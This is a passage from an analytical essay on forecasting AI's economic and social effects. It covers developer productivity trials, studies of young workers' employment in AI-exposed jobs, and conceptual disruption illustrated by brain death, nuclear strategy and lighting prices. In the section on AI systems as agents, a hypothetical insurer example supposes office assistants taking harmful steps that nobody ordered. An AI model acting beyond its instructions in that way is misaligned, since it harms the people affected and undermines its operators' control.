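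These refusals very likely make AI look less useful than it was, since people would mostly hold back the work where it helps them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals.

METR did not measure how much work the developers held back, but we can calculate the effect of different amounts. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, a saving of 90%. If a tenth of the new developers' work was missing and would have had the same saving, their true saving was 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 13%, three times the measured figure. If AI would have saved only 40% on the missing tenth, the true saving was about 8%. For AI to have halved their total time, more than half of their work would have to be missing, with savings as large as in that developer's example. METR thinks the problem affected a minority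 of tasks, so the measured figure could miss a useful speedup but probably not a doubling of speed among participants. The calculation leaves out developers who did not take part, who may have gained the most.

### Bounds on missing results

When some participants' results are missing, researchers can calculate the range of possible answers without guessing how those people would have done. Suppose 100 developers are eligible for a trial and 60 supply results, each having done enough tasks with and without AI to show whether it helps them. Half of the 60 benefit. If none of the missing 40 would have benefited, the true share is 30%, and if all of them would have, it is 70%. So the share is between 30% and 70% whatever the reason for the missing results, provided the 60 results are correct.

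The range is as wide as the missing share, so it isn't very informative when many people drop out. Researchers can narrow it with an assumption they are willing to defend. METR has reason to believe that people who refuse to work without AI benefit at least as often as those who agree. If so, at least 20 of the missing 40 would benefit, and the range shrinks to between 50% and 70%. Worst-case bounds work less well for average time than for shares, because there is no limit to how much AI could slow somebody down.

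### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Nobody can assign AI to a country's occupations at random, so the dispute over whether it has reduced young workers' employment depends on less direct comparisons. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, was updated in August with payroll records up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divides them into fifths. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The study found no such gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses.

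A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change in one group from the change in another, which removes permanent differences between the groups. It identifies the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed equally without AI, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the groups had similar trends before AI was introduced.

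During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Since mid-2020 it has fallen about 30 points, and the first 13 points of that fall were over by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped there, which is a reasonable objection to blaming the pandemic boom. But their figures imply an average loss of about 5 points a year both before and after the release, so whatever caused the earlier decline may have continued. They describe their results as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused.

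They also adjusted for other differences between the occupations. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how employment in the most exposed fifth changed relative to the least exposed, with standard errors in brackets.

| Adjustment | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | 0.1 (3.1) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −1.1 (3.1) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | 1.5 (3.9) |
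| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | 1.3 (4.8) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | 1.4 (5.0) |

Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the estimate for young workers. This removes a confounder if the pandemic damaged students' education, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The payroll records don't show which explanation is right. With all three adjustments, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3.

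The records also have a selection problem, because they cover only clients of one payroll company that were in the data throughout. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in these records and 2 points in a national survey, whose confidence interval included zero. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it reflects revisions to the survey's population weights. The national gap could still be much smaller than 19%.

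### Interest rates and the use of older workers as a check

The case for interest rates starts with timing. The EIG article shows that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for companies. Two Google employees wrote the article, and Google has an interest in showing that AI did not cause the decline, but anyone with the vacancy data can check the dates.

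Sweden provides another test because its central bank first raised rates in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Researchers report in ProMarket that vacancies began falling immediately after the rate rise. In highly exposed occupations, they fell about 12% relative to other occupations, and the estimate of any further relative fall after ChatGPT's release was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is evidence against AI as the original cause. However, exposed occupations were no more sensitive to interest rates than others, so the rate rise doesn't explain why their vacancies fell further.

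Researchers disagree about whether the American workers most exposed to AI are also in the industries most sensitive to interest rates. EIG considers information, finance and professional services especially sensitive, and finds that these industries employ 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth, against less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that AI exposure and interest-rate sensitivity are negatively correlated. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but little exposed to AI. They concede that their measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which interest rates alone can't easily explain.

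Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use older workers as a negative control, a group on which the technology should have little or no effect but the suspected confounder should have its usual one. A 45-year-old accountant faces the same interest rates as a 23-year-old one, so if rates were responsible, employment should fall for both. A negative control fails if the confounder affects the two groups differently, and EIG shows how this could happen. In its example, an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and dismisses nobody. At the end it has no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. A hiring freeze that applied to everyone would therefore look as if it affected only the young.

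The gap arose mostly through reduced hiring. Atkinson and Yamco, writing for the Dallas Federal Reserve, likewise attribute young workers' lower employment in exposed occupations mainly to fewer people entering work from outside the workforce. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than the ageing effect can explain, and they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. *You're (not) Hired*, a study of official American employment records, also found that some early-career hiring fell suddenly relative to older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT appeared, along with signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic. An immediate fall fits the date of ChatGPT's release, but fits less well with firms' slow adoption of AI.

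### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work confounds estimates of AI's effect on junior hiring, because it makes beginners harder to supervise and teach. They use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations exposed to AI are mostly ones that people can do from home, and the rankings of occupations by the two exposures have a correlation of 0.77. When they analyse each exposure separately, a large increase (two standard deviations) in either one predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analyse both together, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

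A joint analysis relies on jobs where the two exposures differ. Many lawyers and therapists can work from home but have relatively low AI exposure, while few bank tellers and file clerks can work from home but their AI exposure is relatively high. The two exposures have a correlation of 0.77, so there are few such jobs, and the standard error of each effect is about 1.6 times what it would be if the exposures were uncorrelated. If researchers measure one exposure less accurately than the other, they can also mistakenly attribute some of its effect to the other. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that only implausibly large errors in the AI measure could account for their result.

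Brynjolfsson and colleagues replicated a similar analysis as closely as their payroll records allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of hires. They suspect the data sources explain the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and classify many jobs by role, while the payroll analysis defines juniors by age.

Other evidence suggests that remote work played a role, without ruling out AI. Economists writing in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, note that unemployment among young people began to rise before AI spread widely. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found lower earnings for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026). His finding about earnings doesn't contradict the Stanford study, which found the gap in employment and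 very little of it in base pay.

When researchers lack a good measure of a confounder, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple version in 2017, called the E-value. It uses the risk ratio (RR), the probability of the bad outcome in the exposed group divided by the probability in the other group:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

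If 30% of young people trained for exposed jobs were out of work, against 20% of others, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the E-value about 2.4. An unmeasured factor could explain the whole difference if it were linked to both exposure and unemployment by risk ratios of 2.4 each. If one link were stronger, the other could be weaker. If remote work were five times as common in exposed jobs, it would only need to multiply the risk of unemployment by 1.7.

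That seems possible for remote work, but the E-value can't show whether it happened. It also doesn't account for selection bias or several confounders acting together.

There may be no single right way to divide responsibility between AI and remote work. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which machines could then take over. If so, remote work is partly a cause of AI's effect, and adjusting for remote work would hide some of that effect. In firms where neither change alone would have reduced hiring, each is responsible for the whole reduction.

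### What happened at firms that adopted AI

The American studies mostly compare occupations that could use AI, without observing which employers used it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. They found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. They also found the same decline in early-career employment as in the United States, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

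This comparison identifies how adopting workplaces changed relative to the others, so it misses any change that reached both. For example, if employers stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to improve, the decline would appear at adopters and non-adopters alike. About 40% of workers had also used chatbots even where employers did nothing to support them. Employer support almost doubled that share, so the comparison captures less than half of the change from no use to universal use. If effects rise in proportion to use, a 2% limit on the measured difference would allow an effect of around 5% from universal use.

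The records end in December 2024, so they can't show the effect of later tools. The American gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026.

Researchers can learn more by combining methods whose errors are likely to differ, an approach called triangulation. The comparison of occupations may attribute the effects of remote work to AI, while the Danish comparison may miss effects that spread beyond adopters. A result that appeared in both would be stronger evidence than a result from either alone. Triangulation fails when the methods share an error, which could happen here because the studies by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler, EIG, and Humlum and Vestergaard all use versions of the same ratings of which tasks AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained similar results with five other measures, so a fault in those ratings is less likely to explain their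 own finding.

It seems fairly clear that employers cut back on hiring young people for AI-exposed jobs, and that AI didn't start the decline. AI may well explain some of why the gap has widened since 2023, given that it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks and that interest rates have stopped rising. The evidence doesn't yet show how much. Records from 2025 and 2026 that show when each employer adopted AI, and for which tasks, would be more useful than another comparison of occupations.

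### From code written to software used

In studies of programmers, AI can also raise measured output more than it raises the amount of useful work done. Becker and colleagues note that earlier field studies found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or submissions for review. AI can raise all of these by writing longer code or by splitting one job into several. To avoid this problem, METR had developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

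Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A study by He and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but this gain soon faded, while their code remained more complex and triggered more automated quality warnings.

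Bottlenecks explain part of the gap between the increase in code and the increase in releases. The programmer in the earlier example spent 24 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 16 on testing and discussion. If she writes code 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%, the writing takes 8.6 hours. The same week's work now takes 24.6 hours, so she can finish 63% more software. For the gain to be only 30%, either testing and discussion must have taken a larger share of her time from the start, or extra code must create extra work. The persistent complexity that He and colleagues found suggests that extra code may do so. Since 180% was the largest increase, the gap for a typical programmer may also be smaller.

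One possible reason downloads did not rise is that people have limited time to try new programs, so additional releases compete for the same users. Another is that some new software is written for a single office, where it can be valuable even though nobody downloads it. A forecaster predicting economic growth should give more weight to how much software is used than to lines of code, but would still need a measure that includes private software.

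### Small effects and delayed effects

A technology's effects are similarly hard to isolate in national productivity figures. In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity stagnates or falls after firms adopt a major technology and rises later. Firms first spend hours on training and new procedures, and official figures count those hours but leave out most of the value they create.

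Suppose a firm normally produces 100 units a year, and its staff spend a tenth of their time reorganising around AI. If AI makes the rest of their time 5% more productive, output is 94.5 and measured productivity falls by 5.5%. Three years later the reorganisation is over, the staff are 20% more productive than at the start, and output is 120. The early figure understates what the firm achieved because it doesn't count the reorganisation as an investment, while the later figure overstates the gain from that year's work because some of the gain comes from the reorganisation.

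Humlum and Vestergaard think that Denmark in 2024 was in the early part of such a curve. Where employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, supplied their own and provided training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and some had new tasks such as checking AI's work. But these savings are self-reported, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

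A forecaster who sees weak national figures will learn little at first about whether AI's effect is small or large but delayed. Suppose she gives the two possibilities equal odds, and judges that weak figures after three years have a probability of 0.95 if the effect is small and 0.85 if it is large but delayed. The likelihood ratio is 1.12, so her probability of a small effect rises from 50% to only 53%. If the figures are still weak after ten years, and the probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.2, the ratio is 4.5 and her probability rises from 50% to 82%.

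Data on individual firms could show sooner whether a technology's effect is delayed or small. If it is only delayed, the firms that reorganised first should begin to outperform similar firms that reorganised later. If it is small, the firms that reorganised first should eventually stop investing. Long delays do happen, and factories took decades to gain from electricity. But anyone who predicts a delayed effect should also say when they expect it, because otherwise weak figures could never count against the prediction.

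### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can influence its own outcome, an effect called reflexivity, and researchers have to separate this influence from the effects of the technology. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An employer who believes this may stop hiring trainees before AI can do their work. Payroll records would then show a decline in entry-level jobs that appears to confirm the prediction, although part of the decline came from people believing it.

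Moore's law is a well-known example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chip makers and their suppliers came to treat the prediction as a schedule and published joint plans for meeting it. Each company had a reason to keep up, because it could expect its competitors to stay on schedule. The forecast's long success therefore partly reflects coordination, which makes it weaker evidence that progress would be as smooth in an industry without a shared target. The trend also depended on what was physically possible, which coordination could not change.

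A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Before 2000, experts warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. We would expect this if the repairs worked, but also if the danger had been small. Some countries that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that the warnings were exaggerated. But those countries may have relied less on old computers, and they benefited from software that others had already fixed.

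Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of such feedback in a 2020 paper, *Performative Prediction*. Suppose an agency publishes a risk p, and the precautions people take in response make the true risk 0.6 − 0.5p. If the agency announces 60%, the true risk is 30%. If it then announces 30%, people take fewer precautions and the risk rises to 45%. A forecast comes true only if p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. If the agency keeps replacing its forecast with the risk it last observed, its next forecasts are 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and they gradually approach 40%.

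This gradual approach depends on people reacting moderately. If the true risk were 0.9 − 1.25p, where p is the announced risk, the only self-consistent forecast would still be 40%. But announcing 50% would produce a risk of 27.5%, and announcing 27.5% would produce a risk of almost 56%, so each correction would make the next error larger.

Reflexivity also affects how we should judge forecasters. In the first example, an agency that announces 60% looks badly calibrated when the event happens 30% of the time, even though the risk would have been 60% if the agency had reported no danger. The agency would get a slightly better Brier score on average by announcing 42.5% than by announcing the self-consistent forecast, because the higher figure lowers the true risk to 38.75% and makes the outcome a little easier to predict. If it cared only about preventing harm, it would announce 100% and reduce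 the risk to 10%, at least until people learned to discount its warnings.

Some forecasters make their AI forecasts conditional on nobody slowing the technology down. This lets them describe where it is heading without predicting whether governments or companies will heed their warnings. The survey series by Grace and colleagues, from which Sarma and colleagues take their figures on expert opinion, similarly asks AI researchers to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption.

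If a conditional forecast doesn't include the probability of its condition, readers have to estimate that probability themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035 if nobody slows progress and 20% if somebody does. A reader who thinks a slowdown has a 40% chance would calculate an overall probability of 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. Quoting the 70% without its condition would overstate the chance of AGI by 2035. If a slowdown happens, the absence of AGI in 2035 would not be evidence against the 70% forecast.

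Another reason Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions is that a minister can learn little from a 20% chance of an event about whether a policy would change that chance. They suggest asking how forecasts differ under different investments or diplomatic choices. But factors other than those choices may explain the difference. Governments are most likely to slow AI when it is advancing alarmingly fast, so if nobody has slowed it by 2035, that may be because progress was disappointing. The 70% could then be too low for a minister who sees rapid progress and is deciding whether to leave AI alone.

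## How a technology changes the concepts used to judge it

A technology can change what the words in a forecast cover, as the machines changed what "programmers' work" covered. Philosophers of technology call this conceptual disruption. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may lead people to revise that concept, and divides it into gaps, overlaps and misalignments.

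### Gaps, conflicts and misalignments

A conceptual gap occurs when no existing concept fits something new. Hopster and colleagues doubt that taking a fetus out of an artificial womb after forty weeks would count as "giving birth", because birth involves two living beings and this would involve only one. People can usually fill a gap by coining a word, which need not challenge the meaning of any older word. It therefore seems better to define disruption as an interruption in the normal use of a concept or vocabulary than as a challenge to existing meanings. Concept shift is the change of meaning that often follows the interruption.

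An overlap occurs when several concepts fit and people don't know which to use. In the *Introduction* to the same book, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues ask whether a robot that looks and acts like a human is a person or just a machine. Overlaps are often harmless, since a brown dog is both brown and a dog. Problems arise when the concepts exclude each other, or when two accepted tests for one concept give opposite answers, so "conflict" is a better name for the problem. Conflicts are more urgent than gaps, because someone who lacks a word can use a description instead, but a doctor can't use the answer "both dead and alive".

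Misalignments are harder to notice because people can go on using the concept without hesitation. Hopster and colleagues give the example of the democratic public sphere, where citizens debate how to govern themselves. On social media, non-citizens can join those debates on equal terms and help to set the political agenda. The phrase still seems to fit, but citizens are no longer debating only among themselves. Hopster and colleagues have moral and political values in mind, but forecasters can apply the idea more broadly, to any concept that no longer serves the purpose people wanted it for.

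A word's meaning can also change without disrupting its use, as that of "security" did when people began to speak of cybersecurity. Hopster and colleagues call this silent conceptual change. It may cause forecasters more trouble than an open dispute over meaning, because nobody warns them that the old and new figures measure different things.

### Changes that resemble concept shift

Ordinary vagueness is there from the start, whereas concept shift can affect terms that seemed perfectly clear when the writer chose them.

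People can also change their values while their words keep the same meaning. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, discusses a thought experiment in which people urge each other to be chaste one year, then celebrate reproductive autonomy the next, when the contraceptive pill becomes available, with no confusion in between. "Chaste" still means what it did, but people care about it less. An assessor who correctly forecast every effect of the pill might have listed an increase in sex outside marriage as a harm, though many people would now consider it a freedom.

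This is one form of techno-moral change, in which a technology alters people's moral beliefs and practices. Lane lists several ways it happens, including changes in which options people see as open to them or required of them, whom they can form relationships with, and what they owe those people. For instance, once a reliable prenatal test exists, parents who decline it have made a choice that others may ask them to justify. Techno-moral change and concept shift often occur together. In *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, Hillenbrink and Löhr argue that ventilators, autonomous weapons and gene editing challenge the concepts of death, responsibility and health, which pushes people to rethink their norms too. An assessor can usually tell the two apart by asking whether people agree on how to describe what happened and disagree only on whether it was good.

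In machine learning, "concept drift" usually means that the relation between a system's inputs and the right answers has changed. For example, an email with a given text may be more or less likely to be spam this year than last year because spammers have found new phrases. "Spam" still means unwanted bulk email, so engineers can collect newly labelled emails and retrain the filter. New labels would not help with "programmers' work", because labellers would disagree about what the term covers.

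Accusations of moving the goalposts are harder to judge. Suppose a sceptic says that a machine able to pass the bar exam would be a competent lawyer, then denies it when a machine passes. This could be an excuse, but people who can pass the exam can usually also question a client and notice what the client left out, while a machine may pass without being able to do either. The exam would then be a poor test of machines even though it is a good test of people. A fair check is whether the sceptic accepts the new standard when it is inconvenient. A sceptic who now thinks the exam shows little about machines would also have to stop citing the exams that machines fail.

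### Ventilators and death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person who stopped breathing soon lost heartbeat and brain function too, so nobody had to decide which of the three defined death. Mechanical ventilators, which pump air into the lungs, changed this, and by the 1960s hospitals had patients with no detectable brain activity whose hearts were still beating. The two old tests for death, whether a person could breathe unaided and whether their heart was beating, gave conflicting results for these patients.

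Lane contrasts the ventilator with the refrigerator. The refrigerator changed only the means of keeping food fresh, so it was clear that a family who had one no longer needed daily ice deliveries. But once doctors had ventilators, they no longer knew what their duty to the patient required, or whether switching the machine off would be killing.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors treat the permanent loss of brain function as death. The patient had to be unresponsive, without reflexes, and unable to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis, and doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. Doctors needed a name for the condition of patients who were dead by the new test but still warm, with a pulse, and they adopted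 "brain death".

The committee justified the change on the grounds that such patients placed a burden on families and hospitals, and that outdated criteria caused controversy over organs for transplant. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant only the previous December. The philosopher Hans Jonas soon objected that the wish for organs was shaping the definition of death, in effect accusing the committee of moving the goalposts. The objection has some force, but the old tests could now give different answers for the same patient, so keeping either one would also have meant choosing a definition.

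Suppose a hospital planner in 1950 had forecast how many patients with severe brain injuries ventilators would save. To use invented figures, say that of 100 such patients, 60 recover, 30 die when their hearts stop, and 10 are left with a heartbeat and no brain function. Survival is 70% by the heartbeat test and 60% by the brain test, and better record-keeping would not reveal which is correct. The choice of test changes this forecast by only 10 percentage points. It matters far more to a planner forecasting the supply of donor organs, because those ten patients are either potential donors or living people whom it would be murder to take organs from.

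The new definition did not settle every case either. In December 2013 doctors in California declared a girl named Jahi McMath brain-dead, and the state issued a death certificate. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law recognises religious objections to brain death, and she remained legally alive there until 2018.

### Nuclear weapons and superiority

Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that atomic bombs had changed what counted as success in war. His examples included Britain's defence against German flying bombs. On 28 August 1944, the defence's best day, it shot down 97 of the 101 bombs that approached, and four reached London. This was an excellent result against ordinary explosives, but Brodie pointed out that Londoners who survived would have considered it a failure if those four had been atomic bombs.

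Air defence had previously worked by attrition. An air force that loses 10% of its bombers on every raid has only 35% left after ten raids (0.9¹⁰), so defenders could win even while most of the bombers got through. With atomic bombs, the attacker might need only one raid, so a forecaster in 1938 could have predicted the interception rate exactly and still been wrong about whether the cities would survive.

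The atomic bomb also made military superiority a less useful concept. Brodie reasoned that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either country's economy, it would matter little if one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000. Governments could still count weapons, but they could no longer tell from the count who would win. Brodie concluded that armed forces, whose main purpose had been to win wars, must now exist chiefly to avert them.

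His reasoning applies only when both sides can do such damage even after being attacked first. In 1961, when the Soviet Union had four launchers for intercontinental missiles, the count still mattered a good deal, and the American agencies were right to want it. By 1974, when both arsenals were huge, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked in exasperation what strategic superiority was and what anyone could do with it, though he later withdrew the remark.

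Political scientists still disagree about whether nuclear weapons help countries get their way. In 2013 Matthew Kroenig found that countries with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to prevail in crises. In the same year Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little sign that nuclear weapons help countries coerce others. If Kroenig is right, superiority still helps predict which side will back down. But it no longer means a good chance of winning a war with tolerable losses, as it did to a general in 1938.

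### Light and the measurement of prices

Economists have measured how misleading the old concept became in lighting. An ordinary price index compares the price of the same product from one year to the next. When households switch products, statisticians usually start tracking the new one at its current price without comparing how well the two products do the job.

Suppose candles rise in price by 20%, households switch to oil lamps that give ten times as much light per penny, and lamp oil then rises by 20% too. The price index rises by 44% (1.2 × 1.2), but the cost of a given amount of light falls by 86%, to 0.144 of its original level (1.44/10). The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes a similar problem with travel. If passengers switch from ships to aircraft and willingly pay twice as much for a faster journey, it makes little sense to record that the cost of the journey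 has doubled.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, avoided this by pricing the light itself in lumen-hours. A candle gives off 13 lumens, so it takes about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours. According to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), he estimated that between 1800 and 1992 the price of light rose three- to fivefold by the usual method but fell more than a hundredfold per lumen-hour. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), he estimated that the usual method overstated price growth by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Together, that factor and the three- to fivefold rise imply that the price per lumen-hour fell about 300-fold.

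Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so the same error affects their output figures. If spending on light rose tenfold and the index rose fourfold, output would seem to have risen 2.5-fold. But if the true price fell 300-fold, output actually rose 3,000-fold. Light is an extreme case, and most goods have changed much less. In an independent estimate for Britain, Fouquet and Pearson (2015), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, also found a large fall in the price of lighting, which dropped 3,000-fold after inflation between 1800 and 2000 while total consumption rose 40,000-fold.

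Nordhaus chose lighting because illumination is the same thing now as it was in 1800 and can be measured in lumens. Few other goods have such a constant measure. A cost-of-living index is supposed to compare the least that people would have to spend in two different years to reach the same level of well-being. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, ask what "the same level" means when new products appear. They imagine spending $1,000 from either the 1893 or the 1993 catalogue of Sears, the American mail-order company. According to official indexes, prices rose more than tenfold over that century, but the later catalogue offers things that nobody had imagined in 1893. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that most people would say they needed three, five or seven times as much money in 1993 to live equally well, but no measurement can show which answer is right.

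People's habits had also changed. Someone living in a suburb today would be very badly off without a car. But Bresnahan and Gordon point out that this person's grandparents lived within walking distance of the shops and met their neighbours on the way, so judging the car's invention from today's standpoint surely overstates its value. They call it an analytical error to assume that tastes stay fixed over decades or centuries.

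### AI systems as agents or objects

AI makes it harder to distinguish agents, which act and can answer for what they do, from objects, which people use. *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (Hopster, 2021) lists agency, personhood, autonomy and creativity among the concepts affected. Several features of agency normally occur together in people. An adult can pursue a goal through steps nobody dictated, can be held legally responsible, and deserves moral consideration. Many AI systems now pursue goals in this way, but the law does not hold them responsible, and philosophers disagree about whether they could ever deserve moral consideration.

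In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of AI companies had warned of such arguments the year before, in reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, about "ever more powerful digital minds". They said such language attributed agency to products and drew attention away from the people accountable for them. They were alleging a misalignment, since they thought people could easily apply the word "agent" to these systems but would do harm by it.

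The choice of concept can change the answer to a forecast question. Suppose an insurer asks what share of accidents with AI office assistants in 2030 will be due to human error. Of 100 accidents, 40 follow from a bad instruction and 25 from a programming fault. In the other 35, the assistant took a harmful step that nobody ordered, and engineers found no fault. An insurer who sees the assistant as a tool might blame those 35 on whoever put it to work, so human error would account for 75% of accidents. One who sees it as an agent would count the 35 as the assistant's own errors, and the human share would be 40%. If the insurer only wants to know who will pay, the tribunal's approach is enough, and nobody needs to settle whether chatbots are agents in any deeper sense.

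This disruption also depends on the concepts people already hold. Hopster and colleagues note that robots would be much less disruptive in a community that already attributes agency to artefacts.

### The argument and its limits

The four cases support a general argument.

1. Anyone who assesses a technology describes its effects in general terms, such as deaths, superiority, prices or human error.
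2. What these terms cover, and what they are useful for, depends on people's practices and on facts they take for granted, for example that breathing and heartbeat stop together.
3. A transformative technology changes some of those practices and facts.
4. An assessment made beforehand may therefore turn out to be inapplicable, because its terms no longer clearly fit what happened, or irrelevant, because they fit but no longer tell people what they wanted to know.

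The argument shows only that a technology may change the concepts used to judge it, because the technology might not affect the practices on which the assessment depends. Refrigerators ended the ice trade without making anyone unsure what "fresh" meant. The size of the problem also varies widely, from ten patients in a hundred in one case to a factor of a thousand in the price of light in another.

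Knowing in advance which terms are at risk would help, and Lane may be too pessimistic in doubting that this is possible. Lane concludes that social disruption has no underlying essence that would let anyone anticipate it. But "death" had two tests that had always agreed, and a forecaster in 1950 who knew what ventilators did could have noticed that the tests might stop agreeing. Forecasters could list a term's usual tests and ask whether the technology could make them disagree. This method would produce some false alarms and would miss cases like superiority, where the test still works but people have lost their reason for using it.

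### Whether the concept itself changes

Some philosophers distinguish a concept from people's conceptions of it. John Rawls held that people share the concept of justice but disagree about what justice requires. Perhaps doctors kept the same concept of death in 1968 and only adopted a better conception of it, or a better test for it. The Harvard committee described irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death", which fits this reading.

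Löhr (2023), in *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, proposes looking at the network of concepts and the inferences people draw from one to another. He argues that a change in those inferences can disrupt a society, whether or not any individual concept has changed. Before 1968, a doctor could infer from a beating heart that the patient was alive, and therefore that nobody was allowed to remove the heart. Afterwards, the first inference failed for some patients. An assessment that relied on it would go wrong even if "death" had kept its meaning in some deeper sense, so forecasters don't need to settle whether the concept itself changed.

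If only the test for a concept has changed, analysts can correct old figures by applying the new test to old records, as Nordhaus did when he recalculated two centuries of lighting prices in lumen-hours. But the old records may contain no relevant data if people now use the concept for a different purpose.

### Fixing a meaning by date

Another objection is that forecasters can prevent the problem by writing the date into the question. If they asked about "programmers' work, as defined by the task list of 2024", the answer in the earlier example would be 80%, however the job changed. This keeps many questions answerable, and it is the right choice when the purpose is tied to the date, for example when a minister wants to know whether the skills that colleges taught in 2024 will still be needed.

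But specifying the date of a word's meaning doesn't help if that meaning didn't settle the case. "Dead, as doctors used the word in 1950" does not settle the case of a patient who has a heartbeat but cannot breathe, because doctors in 1950 checked both heartbeat and breathing and had not ranked them. Even when the old meaning does give an answer, people may no longer care about it. Anyone can look up the price of a pound of tallow candles today, but it is almost useless for working out the cost of lighting a house.

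Price statisticians have long faced this choice. Suppose a household buys 10 kg of beef at £5 per kg and 5 kg of chicken at £4 per kg. Beef then doubles in price, chicken stays the same, and the household switches to 4 kg of beef and 14 kg of chicken. The original basket now costs £120 instead of £70, a rise of 71%. The new basket costs £96 and would have cost £76 before, a rise of 26%. As Bresnahan and Gordon explain, using the first year's purchases exaggerates the true rise in the cost of living and using the last year's understates it, so the true rise is between the two.

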